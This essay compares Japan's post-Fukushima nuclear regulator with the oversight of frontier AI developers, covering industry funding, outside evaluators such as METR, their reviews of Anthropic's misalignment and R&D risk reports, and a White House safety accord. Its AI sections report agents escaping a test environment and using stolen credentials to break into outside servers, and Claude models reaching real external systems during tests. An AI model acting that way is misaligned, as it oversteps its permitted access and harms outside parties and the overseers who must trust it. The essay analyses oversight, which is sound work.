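By September 2026, 15 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had resumed operation and another 17 were at some stage of the restart process, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Fewer are running at any one time. *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the NRA's count as 11 in operation, 20 offline and more than 20 being decommissioned. Ten of the reactors being decommissioned are at the two Fukushima plants, but owners elsewhere also gave up on old reactors, often because the new standards made them too expensive to keep.

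A refusal is better evidence of strictness than a slow review, which can also result from a company's late answers or a shortage of staff at the regulator. In November 2024 the NRA rejected Unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant, the first reactor to fail under the new standards. Its owner was Japan Atomic Power, the company whose prompt work had saved Tokai Daini in 2011. The standards do not allow important buildings to stand on a fault that may move, and the NRA found that the company had not ruled out an active fault beneath the reactor.

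At Tsuruga, the NRA put the burden of proof on the owner, whereas the NSC had given operators the benefit of the doubt in its 1993 decision on blackouts. The NRA had also stopped the review twice, first after finding that the company had rewritten descriptions of its rock samples, and again after finding many other errors in its documents.

TEPCO had similar problems at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and in January 2021 TEPCO reported that some of the plant's intrusion detectors did not work. The NRA gave the second failure its most serious rating. In April 2021 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible, and it lifted the ban in December 2023. Unit 6 restarted in 2026. TEPCO then delayed a second reactor because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear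 Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

It is hard to imagine NISA, which had quietly tolerated the delay to the seismic backcheck, doing any of this to TEPCO.

### The 2023 rule on reactor lifetimes

The 2012 amendments limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA agreed. By 2022 fuel was expensive and the government wanted reactors to run longer. A law passed in May 2023 moved the limit into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers. It kept the 60-year limit but let owners exclude time lost to safety reviews, court orders and similar causes. A reactor idle for twelve years for these reasons could therefore run until it was 72. The NRA's role is now to check for ageing at 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

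The commissioners approved their part of the plan by four votes to one on 13 February 2023. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, saying that no new scientific finding had prompted the change and that it did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that, because time spent on a review would no longer count towards the operating limit, the more carefully the NRA reviewed a reactor, the older that reactor could be when it closed.

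The majority could reasonably answer that how long Japan should use its reactors was a question of energy policy, and that the NRA's job was to judge whether each reactor was safe at a given age. The NRA had held this position since 2020. An old reactor with sound equipment may be safer than a younger one without it. But at least one commissioner who voted in favour, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, complained that a deadline set outside the NRA had rushed the discussion.

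How the rule was prepared looks worse than the vote. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, released documents showing that secretariat officials had discussed the change privately with METI's energy agency. The secretariat acknowledged seven meetings between July and September, before the commissioners had taken up the subject. Its disclosure rules covered meetings with utilities but not with ministries.

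Departments whose laws overlap have to talk to each other. The problem is that the commissioners' staff were working out the details with the promoting ministry before the commissioners had decided what they wanted. The episode also doesn't fit industry capture well, because the pressure came from a government carrying out its energy policy. Separating the NRA from METI was meant to protect it from that kind of pressure.

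Ishiwatari's dissent is still a point in the new structure's favour. The public could see who had voted which way and why.

### Industry ties among commissioners and advisers

In 2014 the government made Satoru Tanaka of the University of Tokyo a commissioner of the NRA. He had taken industry donations while advising on nuclear policy after the accident, and had sat on the board of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum until 2012. A guideline from the previous government appeared to rule out anyone who had held an industry post so recently, but the new government said it would not apply the guideline. Kunihiko Shimazaki left the NRA the same month Tanaka joined. Shimazaki was the seismologist who had led the panel behind the 2002 earthquake evaluation, and utilities had found him a demanding reviewer.

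Some advisers have also stayed. Akio Yamamoto, who had taken more industry money than anyone else on the 2012 standards team, sat on an NRA panel in 2020 with Naoto Sekimura, a University of Tokyo engineer who had advised the old regulators.

Their presence shows that the reform did not replace the small group of experts Japan relies on, but not that these experts gave lenient advice. Shinsuke Yamanaka, whose laboratory had research contracts with the industry, was chairman when the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2. So a professor with industry funding can lead a regulator that rejects a reactor, at least when the evidence about the site is that poor.

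### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The most serious test of the new system began with a whistleblower's tip. Chubu Electric had applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, a plant in the expected source area of a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. To win approval, the company had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might face.

The result of a calculation of this kind depends on details nobody can know in advance, such as how a fault will break. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and had chosen the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that Chubu's staff had picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Anyone who can run the calculation often enough can make almost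 any result look typical this way, and a reviewer who sees only the final 20 has little chance of noticing.

In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers reported on 225 suspect assessments. It confirmed false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 and had too little material to judge the other 17. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Top managers had made an early restart a main target and had harshly reprimanded the team for delays, but the committee did not tie the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. Both men resigned, and Chubu withdrew the applications.

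The NRA handled the tip far better than the old ministry, which had told TEPCO about its whistleblower in 2000. It investigated for months and suspended the review in December 2025. Its secretariat has since given the case the most serious of four ratings and expects to punish Chubu Electric by the end of 2026, according to Japanese media reports cited by Xinhua. Chubu submitted an improvement plan in late November, as Nippon.com reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

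But the NRA had not found the fraud on its own. In September 2023 it had broadly accepted Chubu's figure for the strongest shaking. On 24 November 2026 Tatsumi asked the NRA to start running its own check calculations, and it declined, according to *Akahata*.

The weakest part of the reform is that the NRA still judges a plant largely from calculations the owner makes, even though it has more staff and more legal power than NISA did. A regulator can depend on a company in this way without being friendly to it. For example, Chubu deceived the NRA, which had kept it waiting for more than ten years.

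### Pressure to relax the rules

The NRA has changed how it handles one deadline. New standards required each plant to have a backup control centre that could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. In 2015 the NRA gave owners five years from the approval of a reactor's construction plan to finish the centre. When utilities asked for more time in 2019, the NRA refused, and Kyushu Electric had to stop a running reactor at Sendai in March 2020.

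On 26 August 2026 the NRA said it would count the five years from the start of operation instead. Unit 2 at Onagawa would otherwise have had to stop in December, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. Ziegler (2026) also reported in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* ("Japan extends the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities at nuclear plants") that the change would prevent a shutdown. *Akahata* attributes the change to the utilities' requests.

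The extension may be defensible, because the centre is a backup and the reactor has already met the other standards. But the NRA rejected much the same request in 2019, and the danger of an attack had not obviously fallen since then.

The politics had changed, however. The national energy plan of February 2025 called for maximum use of nuclear power. In June 2026 METI proposed replacing 11 to 14 reactors by the 2050s (World Nuclear News, *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors*, 2026). On the day the NRA announced the new deadline, a council under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi adopted a package that again called for maximum use, this time because of events in the Middle East (Ohno, *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package*, 2026). The shared date does not mean that anyone gave the NRA an order, but the package does show that the NRA was working under a government that wanted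 as much nuclear power as possible.

The no-return rule may be relaxed next. On 8 June 2026 the Liberal Democrats, who had once wanted the rule to cover every official, proposed relaxing it, citing a recommendation by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to make it easier for staff to move between jobs. According to *Akahata*, the newspaper of a party that opposes nuclear power, they also wrote in the proposal that enforcing safety rules must not stop reactors from running. The newspaper may have left out context, but the statement is very close to the assumption that the Diet commission found regulators and utilities had held before the accident.

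On 17 June, a Communist legislator asked Yamanaka, who was still chairman in December 2026, about the plan. Yamanaka said that changing the rule would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and needed careful study. *Akahata* reported that the legislator also accused the NRA at that session of easing its reviews at the industry's request.

### Three verdicts on the reform

Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes "cosmetic" and thought the NRA had shown too little independence or openness. Their best evidence is that parliament lost interest. They offer much less evidence about the NRA. They report that unnamed experts told Kurokawa that Japan's requirements were still below IAEA standards, but they don't say which ones. Kurokawa was also judging how well others had carried out his own commission's advice.

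The article cites criticism of inspections from the IAEA's January 2016 review of the NRA. Philippe Jamet, who led the review team, said that inspectors should be free to go anywhere at any time. But the article omits the team's finding, reported by Claims Journal (2016), that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency. Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, a year before the article appeared, and the new inspections began in April 2020.

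Later IAEA reviews were also favourable. The IAEA noted significant progress in its 2020 follow-up, Nuclear Engineering International reported. It carried out a full review from 26 January to 6 February 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna later told the IAEA that the team had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership".

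The Japanese government, which had invited the reviewers, chose that sentence. Most of the reviewers are senior regulators from other countries, who know the work but may judge colleagues kindly. They mainly compare laws and procedures with the agency's standards. Such a review can show whether the NRA has the authority to refuse a company, but not whether a company's earthquake waves are genuine. The Hamaoka scandal was already public in early 2026, but only because an insider had revealed it.

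The ten-year private inquiry made almost the opposite complaint to Kurokawa's. Suzuki, in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, argues that the NRA tried so hard to be independent that it isolated itself. Suzuki borrows a phrase from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked for the Diet commission, and calls the new standards "homework" regulation. The regulator sets a list of tasks, and an operator that completes them counts as safe. That operator sees no reason to do more, and the regulator has to think of every possible danger itself. Meanwhile, the public hears that Japan has the strictest rules in the world, which Suzuki calls a new safety myth.

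Suzuki's remedy is for the regulator to set goals, let companies decide how to meet them, and talk to the companies more freely. This draws on the approach of Japan's financial regulator, which discusses future risks with banks as well as checking whether they meet minimum standards. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear commissioner, told the inquiry that the NRA's demands were so expensive that they were "killing the industry".

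The Hamaoka case supports half of this argument, since Chubu's staff did treat the review as an examination to pass, and cheated. But setting goals and leaving the method to the company would have given them more room to cheat, and freer conversation would have depended on their honesty. Japan also left severe-accident measures to the operators' judgement before 2011, with poor results. Any new version of this approach would need a regulator able to check the operators' work independently.

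Suzuki's chapter also mentions press reports that commissioners and officials met privately to settle a policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before the public meeting on it. If the reports are right, the NRA was less open than its rules suggested, even though it kept its distance from the utilities.

### Why this is a weak experiment

Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the new regulatory structure. Japan got a new regulator, new powers and new standards within about a year, all after three meltdowns. Regulators and engineers who had just watched a plant explode would probably have been more careful under NISA too, and there is no comparison case in which the old structure stayed in place after the accident.

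Courts and governors could also keep reactors offline. The Otsu District Court halted two units at Takahama in 2016, soon after the NRA had let them restart, and they could not run again until 2017. Governors withheld consent for restarts, and most of the public distrusted the utilities. The small number of restarts alone is therefore not a reliable measure of the NRA's strictness.

Acceptance of nuclear power has since grown as conflict in the Middle East has made fuel more expensive, according to ABC News. The NRA refused to move the anti-terrorism deadline in 2019 but agreed to in 2026, although its legal independence was much the same. Something else must explain the difference, whether political pressure or an honest change of mind.

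The NRA's toughest decisions also did the country fairly little economic harm. Tsuruga 2 and the two Hamaoka reactors had been idle since 2011, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was not generating when the NRA banned fuel movements there. Stopping Sendai in 2020 did take away electricity, but fuel was cheap then. The NRA has yet to stop a running reactor over the owner's objections while the government badly wants the electricity. Punishing Chubu won't test whether the NRA would do so, because the company has already withdrawn its applications.

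## Who pays, employs and gives access to AI safety experts

The utilities' influence over Japanese experts can be seen in donation lists, job histories and the control of plant data. Similar evidence exists for the people who judge the risks of frontier AI. Many of them are closer to the industry than the NSC's examiners were, because they work for the developers. Others work at universities, in government test bodies or for outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer that test its AI models or review its safety claims.

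### Company money in university research

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They used the Scopus database, which takes funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements. They separated companies from public and non-profit bodies by hand and by automatic matching. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%.

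These figures are a lower bound, since authors may leave out a funder. They also miss a lot of company involvement, because a paper by a company's own employees may name no funder. Computing credits count only if the authors acknowledge them. The database did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, before the largest increases in AI spending.

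The share of papers with industry funding also understates the share of researchers who have received it. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of company funding, a researcher with ten papers would have a 65% chance of at least one funded paper, and a researcher with twenty would have an 88% chance. Funding clusters in certain laboratories, so the true figures are probably lower. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), an older study, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point taken money or awards from big technology companies or worked for them. The way funding adds up over a career helps explain this high share. Because one grant in a long career is enough to count, the result is weak evidence of anyone's present dependence on industry.

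Disclosure is uneven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also reports that a policy paper by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, who included Meta's vice-president for AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. These affiliations were not secret, unlike the Japanese donations, details of which reporters had to request from universities. But a legislator could have read the whole paper without learning of them.

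It is harder to show that the money changes research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of publicly or non-profit-funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones, but companies may choose researchers who are already successful. They also found that company-funded papers tend to cite one another, though the effect was only about 2%. They sorted papers into five subfields, none of which was safety, so their results cannot show how much company money reaches the people who assess catastrophic risks.

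Universities probably depend on companies more for models and computing power than for grants. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an older comparison in which the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies produced 90% of notable AI models. A professor who wants to study the inside of a frontier model therefore usually needs permission from the company that made it. Japanese nuclear engineers depended on companies for plant data in much the same way, although they could build a small research reactor.

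### Where researchers go to work

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. The estimate is several years old and covers all of AI. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that tracked established researchers at five top research institutions through their publications and found that 25% moved to industry. The real share may be higher, because this method can miss people who join a company and stop publishing, which is common at the most secretive developers.

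An AI professor whose students mostly hope to join three or four companies has some reason to stay on good terms with them, as in Japanese nuclear engineering. But AI developers compete fiercely for staff, while Japan's utilities had regional monopolies and lobbied together through FEPC. A researcher who falls out with one AI developer may be able to work for another, although one who thinks that nobody should build these systems has fewer places to work.

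Many senior people in the industry also started in the same place. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Google Brain, a Google research group, as the main training ground for the companies that now build frontier models. Dario Amodei joined it in 2015 and moved to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2016. Chris Olah worked there from 2015 to 2018, then joined OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is now run by Amodei. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to co-found OpenAI. A young field is likely to have a few common origins, as Japanese nuclear engineering did, but in this case the former colleagues became rivals.

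Moves between developers matter less for capture than moves into the bodies that check them. Paul Christiano ran a safety team at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which the outside evaluator METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His career connects a developer, an evaluator and a government institute, but it doesn't show how common such careers are. None of the studies above follows people into or out of government institutes and evaluators. By contrast, METI could count its retired officials at the utilities, because it knew who had worked for it and there were only 12 companies to check.

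### Shares and large donors

Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, so a safety researcher may lose a lot of money if a warning hurts the company. An employer can also use shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it then released most former employees from the agreements. Japanese officials who hoped for utility jobs also had future income at stake, though without a written agreement.

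*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. The company had also recently given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that fund comes to pay for safety research, the researchers' budgets will depend on Anthropic's share price, even if nobody at Anthropic chooses who gets a grant.

Philanthropy already has ties of this kind. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. Most of its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient's grants would appear as non-profit funding in a count like Gnewuch and Ruas's.

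However, a donor of this sort probably pushes experts in a different direction from the Japanese utilities, which wanted to hear that their plants were safe. Open Philanthropy funded people because it thought AI might be catastrophically dangerous. The risk is that its grantees come to agree too much about which dangers matter, and perhaps about which developer is the most responsible. As with the professors on Japan's nuclear policy task force, it is hard to tell whether the money changed people's opinions or went to those who already agreed with the donor.

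### What an evaluator needs from a developer

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It cannot do the work without their cooperation. Anyone can test a released model to some extent, but only the developer can provide unreleased models, training records, internal incident reports and staff to interview.

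Anthropic has gradually given METR more access. For a pilot review of the company's report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model secretly works against its users or developers), METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR (2026) saw five passages omitted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally.

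Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for a team that works on the company's computers and in its offices, and whose access the company can end.

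A month earlier, when Amodei proposed the arrangement, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not independent, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On independence, Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of the companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

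That is close to what Kwak meant by cultural capture, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing it. But social ties only make leniency possible, and one has to read the reviews to see whether METR was lenient. The point about authority is stronger because it applies however honest the evaluators are. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR was there because Anthropic had invited it.

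### METR's October 2026 review

The review METR published on 20 October 2026 predates the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

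Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the resulting risk is low for four reasons. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm. Undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If something does go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage, though the report calls this only "somewhat likely" for the worst kind of hidden misalignment.

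Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safety work stays as good as it was. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

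The internal version also contained examples that the public one did not. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, outsiders who read only the published report could not have known they were too optimistic. This is the best argument for giving evaluators private access. It also shows how much the public depends on them, since nobody else can check whether they interpreted the examples correctly.

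### The November reviews and what Anthropic held back

METR's next reviews looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That affects the October verdict, because faster research produces more capable models sooner. METR had already judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

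In its public August report, Anthropic described the research speed-up as significant but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally true, but it left readers with a more comfortable impression than the company's own staff had.

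METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, drew on much more internal data. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered the assessment and reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, although Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

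For this assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and arguably a safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might help every developer move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR's judgement mattered most there, and readers had to trust it.

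The reviews do not look like the work of a captured evaluator. METR repeatedly said in public that a developer's reasons were not good enough, whereas the NSC let the operators write its reasons for ignoring long blackouts. METR did agree with Anthropic about the level of risk in its October and November reviews, and both may simply be right. But because they agreed, Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to publish a review concluding that one of its models is too dangerous to use.

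### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who feel free to talk to it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

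On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

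ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers both the researchers' reply, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company's public defence on 9 October. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and denied that it fired the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

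Both sides could be partly right. A researcher may break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company may enforce a rule more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. Settling the matter would require the messages, the policy at the time, and records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. OpenAI has not released the details needed for this comparison, and it may have legal reasons not to.

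The effect on other employees is the same whether OpenAI or the three are right. The three feared that what OpenAI said about their dismissal, inside and outside the company, had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell METR less. The ministry had a similar effect on people in the nuclear industry when it informed TEPCO about its whistleblower in 2000, though that whistleblower had gone to a regulator with legal powers, while METR was at OpenAI by invitation.

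The researchers could publish their account at once, and the international press covered it within days. Ikuro Anzai had neither advantage at the University of Tokyo in the 1970s.

### Critics inside and outside the companies

The clearest difference between frontier AI and the nuclear village, with its safety myth, is what insiders say about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a researcher still employed at Anthropic gave that estimate in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The inquiries and court records contain no comparable statement by a serving TEPCO engineer.

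More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In *DW11's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, DW11 (2026) noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. OpenAI's account shared the letter, so signing it took less courage than one might assume from the number of signatories, at least there. The letter is good evidence that employees are free to say the technology is dangerous, but weaker evidence that they are free to say their employer is handling it badly.

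Warnings about AI's dangers can also suit a company. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a responsible developer raises standards for the whole industry, and does so much more effectively from the frontier. On that view, the greater the danger, the more it matters that Anthropic stays ahead. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an outside critic who had listed nine complaints about the company, including its draft of a federal law that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, defended the rest, and said that something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of its size. A Japanese utility of the 1990s is very unlikely to have answered a critic that way, but Amodei could reply courteously without conceding on policy.

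Some critics have posts that no developer controls. Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, have warned about advanced AI for years and are still among the most prominent academics in the field. Hiroaki Koide also kept his job at Kyoto University, but retired at a junior rank. But Bengio and Russell were already famous when they became critics, so their careers are weak evidence of the prospects of a young researcher who depends on a developer for computing credits and a reference.

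Government test bodies are independent in a different way, because taxpayers fund them. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers to let it test models before release, but it publicly reported that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in an unauthorised way during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that report and covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests.

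Anthropic found the fourth of those cases only because METR had asked for records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had seen anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and reported no other cases as serious. It still ran this larger search itself, using its own model.

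Even a fully independent expert would lack an agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on the tests only because its developer's training taught it to. Critics of Japan's regulators could show that the NSC had not followed the IAEA's guidance on tsunamis. Someone who suspects an AI evaluator of leniency has no such document to compare with the evaluator's judgement, so capture is harder to prove or rule out.

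## Who writes and checks the safety rules for frontier AI

Several groups are trying to write the standard that AI evaluators lack, and the developers are furthest along. In late 2026 an American frontier developer works under its own safety framework, a voluntary accord with the White House, a few state laws and, if it sells in Europe, the EU's AI Act. These rules differ most in who drafts them, who checks compliance and who can stop a model.

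### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will have ready before a model crosses that threshold.

A frontier AI company's own staff write its safety framework, run most of the tests and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its executives and board can hold a model back, but they can also rewrite the framework. Publishing the framework limits them somewhat, because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised.

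### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now listed under SpaceX) signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
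- an internal team to make sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also commits companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense.

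Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the industry accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objected that companies could still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

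The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

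A company must therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards the auditor would presumably check. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to its board. The terms in the press reports do not mention publication.

Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. But after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to register those firms, inspect their work and punish them for bad audits. No comparable body oversees AI auditors.

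Japan's voluntary severe-accident programme of 1992 was stricter than the accord in one respect, because the regulator checked the utilities' measures during its ten-yearly plant reviews, at least until 2003. The accord gives no government agency that job, but it does provide for outside auditors and a board committee, which the Japanese programme lacked. A conscientious auditor might find problems that a busy ministry would miss, provided the company gives the auditor enough access.

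American companies have promised outside checks before. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies promised internal and external security testing that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three years later, the accord at least has dates and names a committee to receive the reports.

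### Laws, bills and the power to stop a model

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, but a company does not need the state's permission to release a model. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Under both laws, companies decide most of what their frameworks say and can be penalized for not following them.

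The EU's AI Act goes further. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the most capable models, with input from about a thousand participants, and developers had their own workshops with the drafters. A company can sign the code or show compliance with the Act another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. On paper, this makes it a stronger regulator than Japan's NSC and NISA, which could not have ordered existing nuclear plants to meet new safety standards, at least on the usual reading of Japanese law.

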